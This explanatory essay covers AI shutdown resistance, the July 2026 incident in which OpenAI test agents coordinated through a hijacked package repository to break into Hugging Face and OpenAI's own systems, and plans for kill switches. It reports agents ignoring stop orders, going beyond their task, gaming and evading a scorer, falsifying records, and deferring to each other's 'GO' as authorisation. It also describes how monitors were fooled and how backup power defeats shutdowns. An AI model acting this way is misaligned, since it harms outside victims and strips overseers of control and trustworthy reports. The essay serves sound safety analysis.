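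An AI agent told to shut down has to distinguish its operator from an impostor. Facebook's locked data centres and BitLocker's recovery keys posed the same problem. Gemini usually obeyed its operator, but it also obeyed most impostors. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the impostors, but without signatures it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests. Its perfect score with signatures suggests that it ignored those requests more because it doubted their source than because it was reluctant to stop. This is only a guess, because in most of the failures without signatures, across all the models, the agent kept working and never addressed the request.

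In the real conversations, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had verified the signature. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly done. Kimi K3 treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

These failures are milder than the ones Palisade counted. A model that keeps working after being told to stop is disobeying, but it leaves the off switch intact, and the researchers blocked any commands that the models issued. They also note that an agent would get a perfect score if it persuaded its operator never to send the request to stop. The tests cover only programming work and goals that came from the task itself.

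Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily recognised the benchmarks as tests but found the real conversations about as lifelike as records of real use. The four models with the lowest overall rates, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, never failed to stop in those conversations. This is mildly reassuring, although the scoring rules differed from those for the benchmarks.

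Most of the tests developers have published concern misbehaviour other than resisting shutdown. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, followed up Anthropic's blackmail experiment with four different failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model that almost always stops when told to can therefore still overstep its limits about half the time when nobody tells it to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

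### An action chosen in the situation

In conventional cases, owners lose control of a machine because of how somebody built its software. Conficker disabled safe mode because its makers programmed it to, and one faulty file in CrowdStrike's update made computers crash repeatedly. In both cases an engineer could find the cause by reading the code or the file, and predict what the next machine would do.

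The model o3 chose to interfere with a shutdown based on the task, the warning and the commands available to it, without anyone having written a step that told it to. Choosing in this sense doesn't require awareness or a wish to live. In 21 of the first 100 runs, the model did something else. Because nobody programmed the behaviour, engineers cannot find it by reading a program. They have to run the model many times and count how often it interferes, and the count holds only for situations like the ones they tried.

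One clear sentence of instruction ended the resistance in several models, but the Conficker worm could not be stopped that way. However, a fixed program that fails to prevent a shutdown can't come up with another method, while a model may look for one, as the agent at PocketOS did when its login failed.

Palisade's researchers kept control throughout the experiments. The models disabled a shutdown program inside the sandbox that held their tools, but the researchers could still end a run from outside it.

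## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Like Palisade's researchers, OpenAI could have ended its agents' runs from outside the sandbox in July 2026, but for most of the month it did not know it needed to. During a cybersecurity test, agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack without any person telling them to.

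Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents themselves most closely. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the messages to the agents that wrote them and read the agents' reasoning before each message.

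### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's sandboxes for such tests had no direct internet connection. Agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a program that downloads packages of code and keeps copies. Artifactory could reach the internet, and agents using it could see traces of what other agents had fetched.

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed for its task. It left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them send internet requests through Artifactory.

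OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions on which staff noticed some of this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
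- On 5 July, responders investigated why Artifactory had crashed the night before. The agents' traffic had overloaded it, and some agents had made themselves administrators.

After the crash, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed a login that many agents had shared and blocked the known route to administrator access. The rebuild also wiped the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again by another route just after midnight UTC, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

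OpenAI says the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Its responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. OpenAI's staff investigated their alerts but did not connect the findings, whereas at Knight Capital nobody read the warning emails.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret piece of data, the *flag*. Many tasks are unintentionally impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 percent of tasks, the specified vulnerability cannot lead to the flag.

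OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. On the evening of 8 July, one that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task had no solution. It had noticed that other agents were using the same Artifactory and that it could create folders there, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names.

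Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. They assumed a scorer would read their *transcripts*, the records of their reasoning and actions, and fail them for cheating. Over the next four days, they put much of their work into defeating this second check, which OpenAI was not using.

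About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose usual cybersecurity safeguards OpenAI had switched off to measure what its models could do at their most capable.

### Breaking into Hugging Face

PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted Hugging Face dataset that seemed relevant to the test and asked whether anyone had a login. That request led to the attack.

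| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents take over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. They later use it as a base. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posts them on the board. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal its own passwords by uploading a specially made dataset. |
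| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first commands on a Hugging Face server. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators. |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face's private source code. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all. They also obtained passwords for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. Hugging Face said it had no evidence that they tampered with its public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

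Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them. The 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by then, yet the remaining agents got into Hugging Face's internal network and took the source code a day later. The passwords and instructions were on the board, so the group could continue without its central members, as Conficker's peer-to-peer network could.

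### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, perhaps from records of earlier ExploitGym runs. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

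The agents' reasoning about the scorer explains their persistence better than a search for an answer key does. Many agents already had their flags and were confident that their tasks had no proper solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them. According to OpenAI's summary, reasoning about the scorer also kept many agents working on the attack days after they had found the right flag.

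Some agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. The first to run commands on a Hugging Face server hoped to find old logs that could "help broader ecosystem", meaning the other agents. Wijk and colleagues do not list damaging Hugging Face or escaping from OpenAI among the agents' motives.

### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI. Axios reports that when the company asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, their safety guardrails blocked the work. The guardrails could not distinguish the victim of an attack from someone planning one, much as BitLocker could not distinguish a technician from a thief. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords from leaving the company.

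Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and estimated that they were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days. The blogger skybrian quotes this reconstruction in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. It also alerted Modal, and the agents lost their base there. Some agents noticed that their logins no longer worked. One concluded from the errors that the server was busy and decided to wait.

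OpenAI had no part in stopping the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its involvement only on 20 July, while investigating a different break-in. Responders found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

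Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers to an intruder, as in an ordinary break-in. OpenAI, by contrast, could still have stopped its agents, but it did not know it had reason to.

### The takeover of OpenAI's own computers

OpenAI was investigating a break-in to its own research computers. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to verify administrators. They left material for recovering the key in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found it and made themselves administrators again. The first group had lost its access to Hugging Face by then, but its work was still in place, so the new group did not have to repeat it.

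OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but most of the serious damage came afterwards. By 14:43 agents had stolen passwords that let them read 956 stored secrets. At 15:59 they broke out of their container and took control of the machine it ran on, and from there they gained administrator access to the whole cluster. At 17:34 agents solved one of the challenges they had been set in the ExploitGym test. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

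That night, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that they had used for messages. By 23 July, teams had reported shutting down everything that ran on the research model's family, but on 29 July OpenAI found one more version still in use. By late August, OpenAI had started work on tools to halt such runs faster.

The company says the events did not affect customer data or its products. It also found no evidence that the agents' intrusion into its own network contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, which had already ended.

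### Six days on site

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They estimate that these captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had locked away the main research model, so the researchers could only study what it had already done.

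They nearly published with much less evidence. After the first visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later calculated held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. They made some of their most important findings only on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied the rest.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and let them quote at most thirty excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

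The researchers used that access to assign most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and their accounts tended to favor the agents they were reading about. One described a disguised attempt to insert malicious code without noting that it was deceptive. The researchers found no case of the model misleading them on purpose, but they cannot rule it out. The message counts and dates are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of motives, which depend more on the model's judgement.

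The agreement with OpenAI also left out some of the most important questions. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the break-in of 19 July, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI's own account is the main source on these subjects.

### Would one repair have been enough?

Four of the causes at OpenAI would be familiar to any security engineer: a repository that did not isolate its users, faulty tasks, a route to the internet and weak monitoring. Nobody has rerun the test with only one of them fixed, so any estimate of how much each fix would help relies partly on judgement.

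If Artifactory had kept its users apart, the agents would not have had the board that carried nearly all their messages. A few agents also passed files through outside websites, but it is hard to see how hundreds could have found each other that way, so an attack on this scale probably would not have happened. A smaller attack might still have happened, because a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and discovered how to make a server reveal its passwords. As early as 13 May, another agent had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file.

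Repairing the tasks would have removed most of the agents' reason to cheat. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. But if 30 to 40 percent of all tasks are impossible (about 270 to 360), deleting those 198 would have left at least 70 impossible ones. The models had presumably found the flags for these remaining tasks by some unintended route. With tens of thousands of agents running, a few stuck agents could still have started a board. OpenAI also says that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure that every task can be solved as intended.

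Disconnecting Artifactory from the internet is the only repair that would have protected Hugging Face by itself. OpenAI could have done this after loading Artifactory with the packages its agents needed. Instead, on 5 and 6 July, it blocked the flaws it knew about and left the connection in place, which was a much weaker fix. Disconnecting Artifactory would not have prevented the message board, though, and might not have prevented the takeover of OpenAI's own machines, which were on the same internal network.

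Better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alerts. OpenAI says that its current system, in which AI models read the agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI has since improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so it would be surprising if the system missed the same events. Staff already knew about a message board when they decided on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI now also requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, and this rule might have mattered more than the new monitor.

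Hugging Face had weaknesses too. Its users had left working logins in public, and its software for reading datasets had flaws that nobody had reported or patched. Cancelling the logins would have slowed the agents down, perhaps by a lot, because OpenAI has seen no sign that they managed to create accounts of their own.

OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside their task when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. At that rate, about seven of the 700 agents in the attack would still have taken part. But the agents influenced each other, so the number could have been zero, or much higher if those seven had persuaded others to join.

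### Knowing that it was out of bounds

These weaknesses made the attack possible, but a fixed script would not have exploited them, just as it would not have got past the failed login at PocketOS. The agents did three things that had not happened in any of the earlier failures in live systems.

First, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues looked for this behaviour systematically in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they cannot say how common it was. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, listed the instructions it had broken only after the damage, when its user asked.

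Few agents acted on their doubts. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 percent of them used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Some of the difference is because the agents that found the board were mostly already looking for ways to cheat. A few agents did refuse, including one that read about the break-in, called it "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Two others were probably involved in the hacking, but one asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner through a hacked account, and the other vetoed the idea as deceptive.

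Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to reach anyone. OpenAI could easily fix the second problem by giving agents a reporting channel, though Wijk and colleagues note that these agents did not look for one.

Second, the agents organised themselves. While one coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents passed parts of their work to others. They agreed on words for claiming a job, pausing it and vetoing it. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to try a risky technique for the rest. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they began to sign messages with private keys, the method Conficker's makers used to protect their orders. Nineteen agents published keys that day.

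The copies of Guan and colleagues' AI worm also divided up their targets, but they did so in a laboratory and pursued a goal that people had given them, whereas OpenAI's agents took on goals from each other. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because its instructions did not cover that. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. But the agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

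Third, the agents altered evidence, mainly to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, and as far as they could tell, all of those records came from small tests. The Morris worm also covered its tracks, but only in ways that Morris had programmed.

OpenAI's training had rewarded some of this behaviour, although OpenAI did not program any of it. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also thinks the message boards grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

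This makes the incident hard to classify as either an error or an intrusion. OpenAI can close each route that its agents used, but a tendency to look for routes would remain until training changed it. This is why the July repair of Artifactory failed within two days. However, the tendency did no harm to Hugging Face until the agents had a way out, so conventional security could have contained it.

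### Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test

A model from another company also attacked outsiders during a cybersecurity test that July. The UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

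Both tests allowed outside access and were missing safeguards, so OpenAI's research model was not the only one to go beyond its task under those conditions. Wijk and colleagues also cite the institute's incident report in noting that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

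## Plans for stopping an AI system from outside

Hugging Face ended the July 2026 attack by cutting off the agents' access, and OpenAI later stopped the agents itself. Researchers and lawmakers have also planned for emergencies in which the company running an AI system cannot or will not stop it. A Brown University study found that US officials had no quick legal way to cut the power to such a system, and that backup power could keep the machines running anyway. Several politicians have proposed bills to require an AI "kill switch", but none had become law by November 2026.

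### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise one last:

| Step | Who can act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
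| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Stop the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
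| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, owners of shared data centres | Many private companies have to block every route, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that people can find. In a full catastrophe, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new logins through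 the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

Parts of this have already happened. In July, OpenAI's agents created 22 administrator accounts for themselves, and some agents falsified records. But the data centre's staff could still switch off the rented servers, so a power cut would matter only if the staff refused, could not be reached or also believed the false records.

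Several steps in a shutdown plan could fail for the same reason, because a capable AI system could persuade or deceive the people who would order the shutdown, or corrupt the computers that would carry it out. Suppose each of the first five steps has a one-in-five chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail in about one incident in 3,000. If the system defeats all five together in one incident in 20, complete failure is at least 150 times as common. Nobody knows the real figures, and no AI system is known to have defeated all five steps.

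### What AI companies can stop themselves

The first three steps belong mainly to AI companies. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its agents more than five and a half hours after the first alert. A faster system alone would have changed little that day, because the delay came before the halt order.

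OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes probably matters more. Fortune (2026) reports that the same procedures require monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, so the pause rule would have required OpenAI to stop the agents by about 12:34, roughly two hours before they had the passwords to its stored secrets.

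Stopping a model's output doesn't remove what it has left behind. The agents that took over OpenAI's machines that day used material an earlier group had stored six days before. Thirty-five seconds is also too slow for some accidents, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. A false alarm would then interrupt useful work, but an interrupted training run is much easier to fix than a break-in.

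OpenAI has also paused work for longer periods. In August it announced it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also paused its largest training run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

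No law required these pauses. OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to "halt further development" if a model reached the highest level of risk, but Fortune (2026) noted in July that the promise was voluntary, and by August the company was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause.

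Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. According to Axios, it ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. AI models usually had to write out their reasoning in a similar way when working on a hard problem, so METR concluded that the models of early 2026 would have found it very difficult to get past the monitors.

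Companies can buy a product for the second step, cancelling logins. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the logins the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The switch presumably works only for logins that MuleSoft's software knows about, and the PocketOS agent used one it had found in an unrelated file.

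### Closing the building or cutting its cables

Switching off a single site is easy if its operator agrees. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, calls a local switch "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." He thinks the bigger obstacle is that companies have little incentive to use one, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against this, but OpenAI was pausing its own unreleased models, whereas a data centre operator would be cutting off a paying customer because someone else told it to.

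Officials also have to find the building where the system is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones where companies train their models.

If the operator refuses, the authorities could try to cut the site's network connections. This would achieve much of what a power cut would, because an isolated agent can't attack anyone outside or copy itself to another site. A single command took Facebook's whole network off the internet in 2021, but it came from inside the company. Officials acting from outside would have to find every carrier that serves the building and get each one to act. One missed route might be enough for the agent to reach the internet, just as a few unblocked domain names were enough for Conficker's makers to reach infected machines.

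### How backup power defeats a power cut

A data centre has equipment that takes over whenever the grid supply falters:

1. An *uninterruptible power supply* switches the computers to batteries almost instantly.
2. The batteries last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead, which drives the supply while a diesel engine starts.
3. The generator then runs the site. Depending on the design, the site may stay off the grid until a person reconnects it.

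Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, where data centres are densely clustered, has had three such events since 2024.

NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its *Incident Review* describes the first. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a power line. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to restore the line, which caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. Many data centres have equipment that counts such dips and disconnects them from the grid after three in a minute. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. In all, about 1,500 megawatts moved to backup power, all of it disconnected by the data centres'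 own protective equipment rather than by the utility.

The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, when another line in the area failed and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power. That was almost 4 percent of the demand on the whole system run by PJM, the area's grid operator. According to PJM, the first data centres to disconnect pushed up the voltage, which drove a second group off the grid. Power Magazine observes that each of these transfers was "a clean success" from inside the buildings.

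A utility that deliberately cut off a data centre would set off the same sequence. The generators are on the operator's site, so officials who went to the utility because the operator would not cooperate would still need the operator's help. They could block fuel deliveries, but would then have to wait for the fuel on site to run out. A sudden disconnection can also disturb other customers' supply. PJM needed nine minutes to bring its system back within limits in July 2026, though it would presumably manage a planned disconnection more smoothly.

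Grid operators want data centres to disconnect from the grid less readily. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write binding standards, and PJM expects the rules on staying connected through voltage dips in 2027. The standards would keep data centres on the grid through a brief fault, but there is no reason to expect them to eliminate backup generators. The government sometimes depends on those generators. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to run their backup generators during a heatwave so that residents would have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

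Some new data centres won't have a grid connection to cut, because AI companies are building their own power plants rather than waiting for the grid. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites a count of about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation now supplying US data centres, with another 90 gigawatts announced or planned. If companies built all of it, which is far from certain, it could supply nearly as much power as PJM's region was using on the morning of 22 July.

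### Why US officials could not lawfully act fast

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules make no provision for disconnecting an industrial facility quickly, or for the possibility that activity inside a data center could endanger people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response.

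Officials could go to court, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily. But the agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court issued an order. In Palisade's laboratory tests, which used easy targets, each copy took up to an hour. Even if a judge took only a day to rule, a program spreading at that speed could make 24 copies in succession in that time. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

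This legal gap matters most when the facts are in dispute. The mid-sized firm in the example could show a judge weeks of normal-looking logs, and the judge would have to decide whether to believe the firm or the hospitals. The gap doesn't matter if the operator cooperates, and it might not matter much in an obvious catastrophe.

Congress could let an official order a disconnection immediately and have a court review it afterwards. That would remove the wait for a judge, but the generators would still be running. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize existing proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and giving too little detail about how anyone would do it.

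### Different incidents, different switches

Officials might also choose the wrong switch. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*, an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that different incidents call for different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can block the criminal's network address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take several broader measures and a lot of coordination. Each kind of switch can also be narrow or broad. Disconnecting one chip affects one job, while disconnecting a data centre affects all its customers.

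Feldgoise and colleagues want several questions answered before anyone gives an order: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls the means of doing so, how officials can reach them, and how officials will check that it worked.

In July, nobody could have answered the first question in time, so OpenAI would not have used even a perfect kill switch until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face could still cut off the agents' access, which is a job for the developer and the cloud provider in the second step of the Brown ladder. People who don't know where an attack comes from may therefore be able to stop it, as long as they control something the attacker needs.

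A switch inside the chips would work even if a site had backup power. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall that each chip could require a message from the authorities every minute to keep running, so the authorities could stop a site by withholding the messages.

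This would create a new way for ordinary faults to shut down computers. A site would need about 526,000 messages a year. If each message had an independent one-in-a-million chance of not arriving, each site would stop needlessly about once every two years, and a network failure like Facebook's could stop all of a company's sites at once. Chips could tolerate a few missed messages, but a rogue system could then run for that much longer. The chips would also have to resist tampering, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to agree to the scheme.

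### Bills, an executive order and a refusal

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, helped introduce the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in summer 2026. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to the New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to throttle or terminate an out-of-control model. DW explains that the company would disable or slow several technical processes rather than use a physical switch. The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

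O'Grady (2026) objects in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that a mandatory switch is a backdoor. The Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s, had a built-in way for the authorities to read messages, which attackers could have tried to use too. His objection is strong against a switch in every chip or a direct government connection to company systems. It is weaker if the government only gives an order and the company carries it out with controls it already has, as OpenAI does. The law would then give attackers little new to steal, although they might try to forge an order.

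Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen call an AI kill switch good science fiction but bad policy in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive was ambivalent about the bill, although his company had just been the victim of an AI attack. He wanted companies to be required to report such attacks publicly, but did not endorse letting the government throttle models. The bill also offers little protection against a self-copying program built on an open-weight model, because no developer could switch off the copies.

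Other proposals deal with reporting. An article from the Office of Rep. Lieu mentions a seven-day deadline for reporting an incident to a federal department, and a 48-hour deadline for the department to tell Congress about the most serious incidents. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted less than five days, from their first foothold to their removal, so reports on that schedule would mostly help prevent future attacks.

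Three broader bills would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. That could help with incidents like OpenAI's, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Executive orders mainly direct state agencies, so the state would probably need legislation to make companies install a kill switch. Two weeks later, *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, argued that a switch would not be enough. One reason, according to Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School in Hall, is that a switch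 is useless to a company that hasn't decided in advance how to respond when something goes wrong.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its title from a remark about AI "created in the US". The remark suggests one argument against a purely national switch, which is that Britain could stop machines within its borders but not a system running in Virginia.

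None of these measures settles when a shutdown would be justified. Frazier (2026) finds in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified, who would order it and what it would cover. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected a faulty program but likewise had no clear guidance on when to do it.

### Last resorts

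All six steps depend on the system running in a limited number of places. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer explored three ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI.

The electromagnetic pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, which can damage electronics across a wide area. It would damage hospitals and power grids along with the AI, and would not affect any copies outside the area.

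The internet can't be shut down from one place. It consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, and all their operators would have to disconnect, including those in countries that opposed the shutdown. A shutdown would isolate copies of an AI system but leave them running. It would also prevent the people trying to remove the copies from communicating with each other over the internet. This happened on a small scale in 1988, when sites turned off their mail and missed the instructions for stopping the Morris worm.

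The third method would use "hunter/killer" AI programs to track down and disrupt the rogue system. To work everywhere, these programs would have to spread about as widely as their target and run on computers whose owners had never agreed to it. Their makers could lose control of them, much as Morris lost control of his worm.

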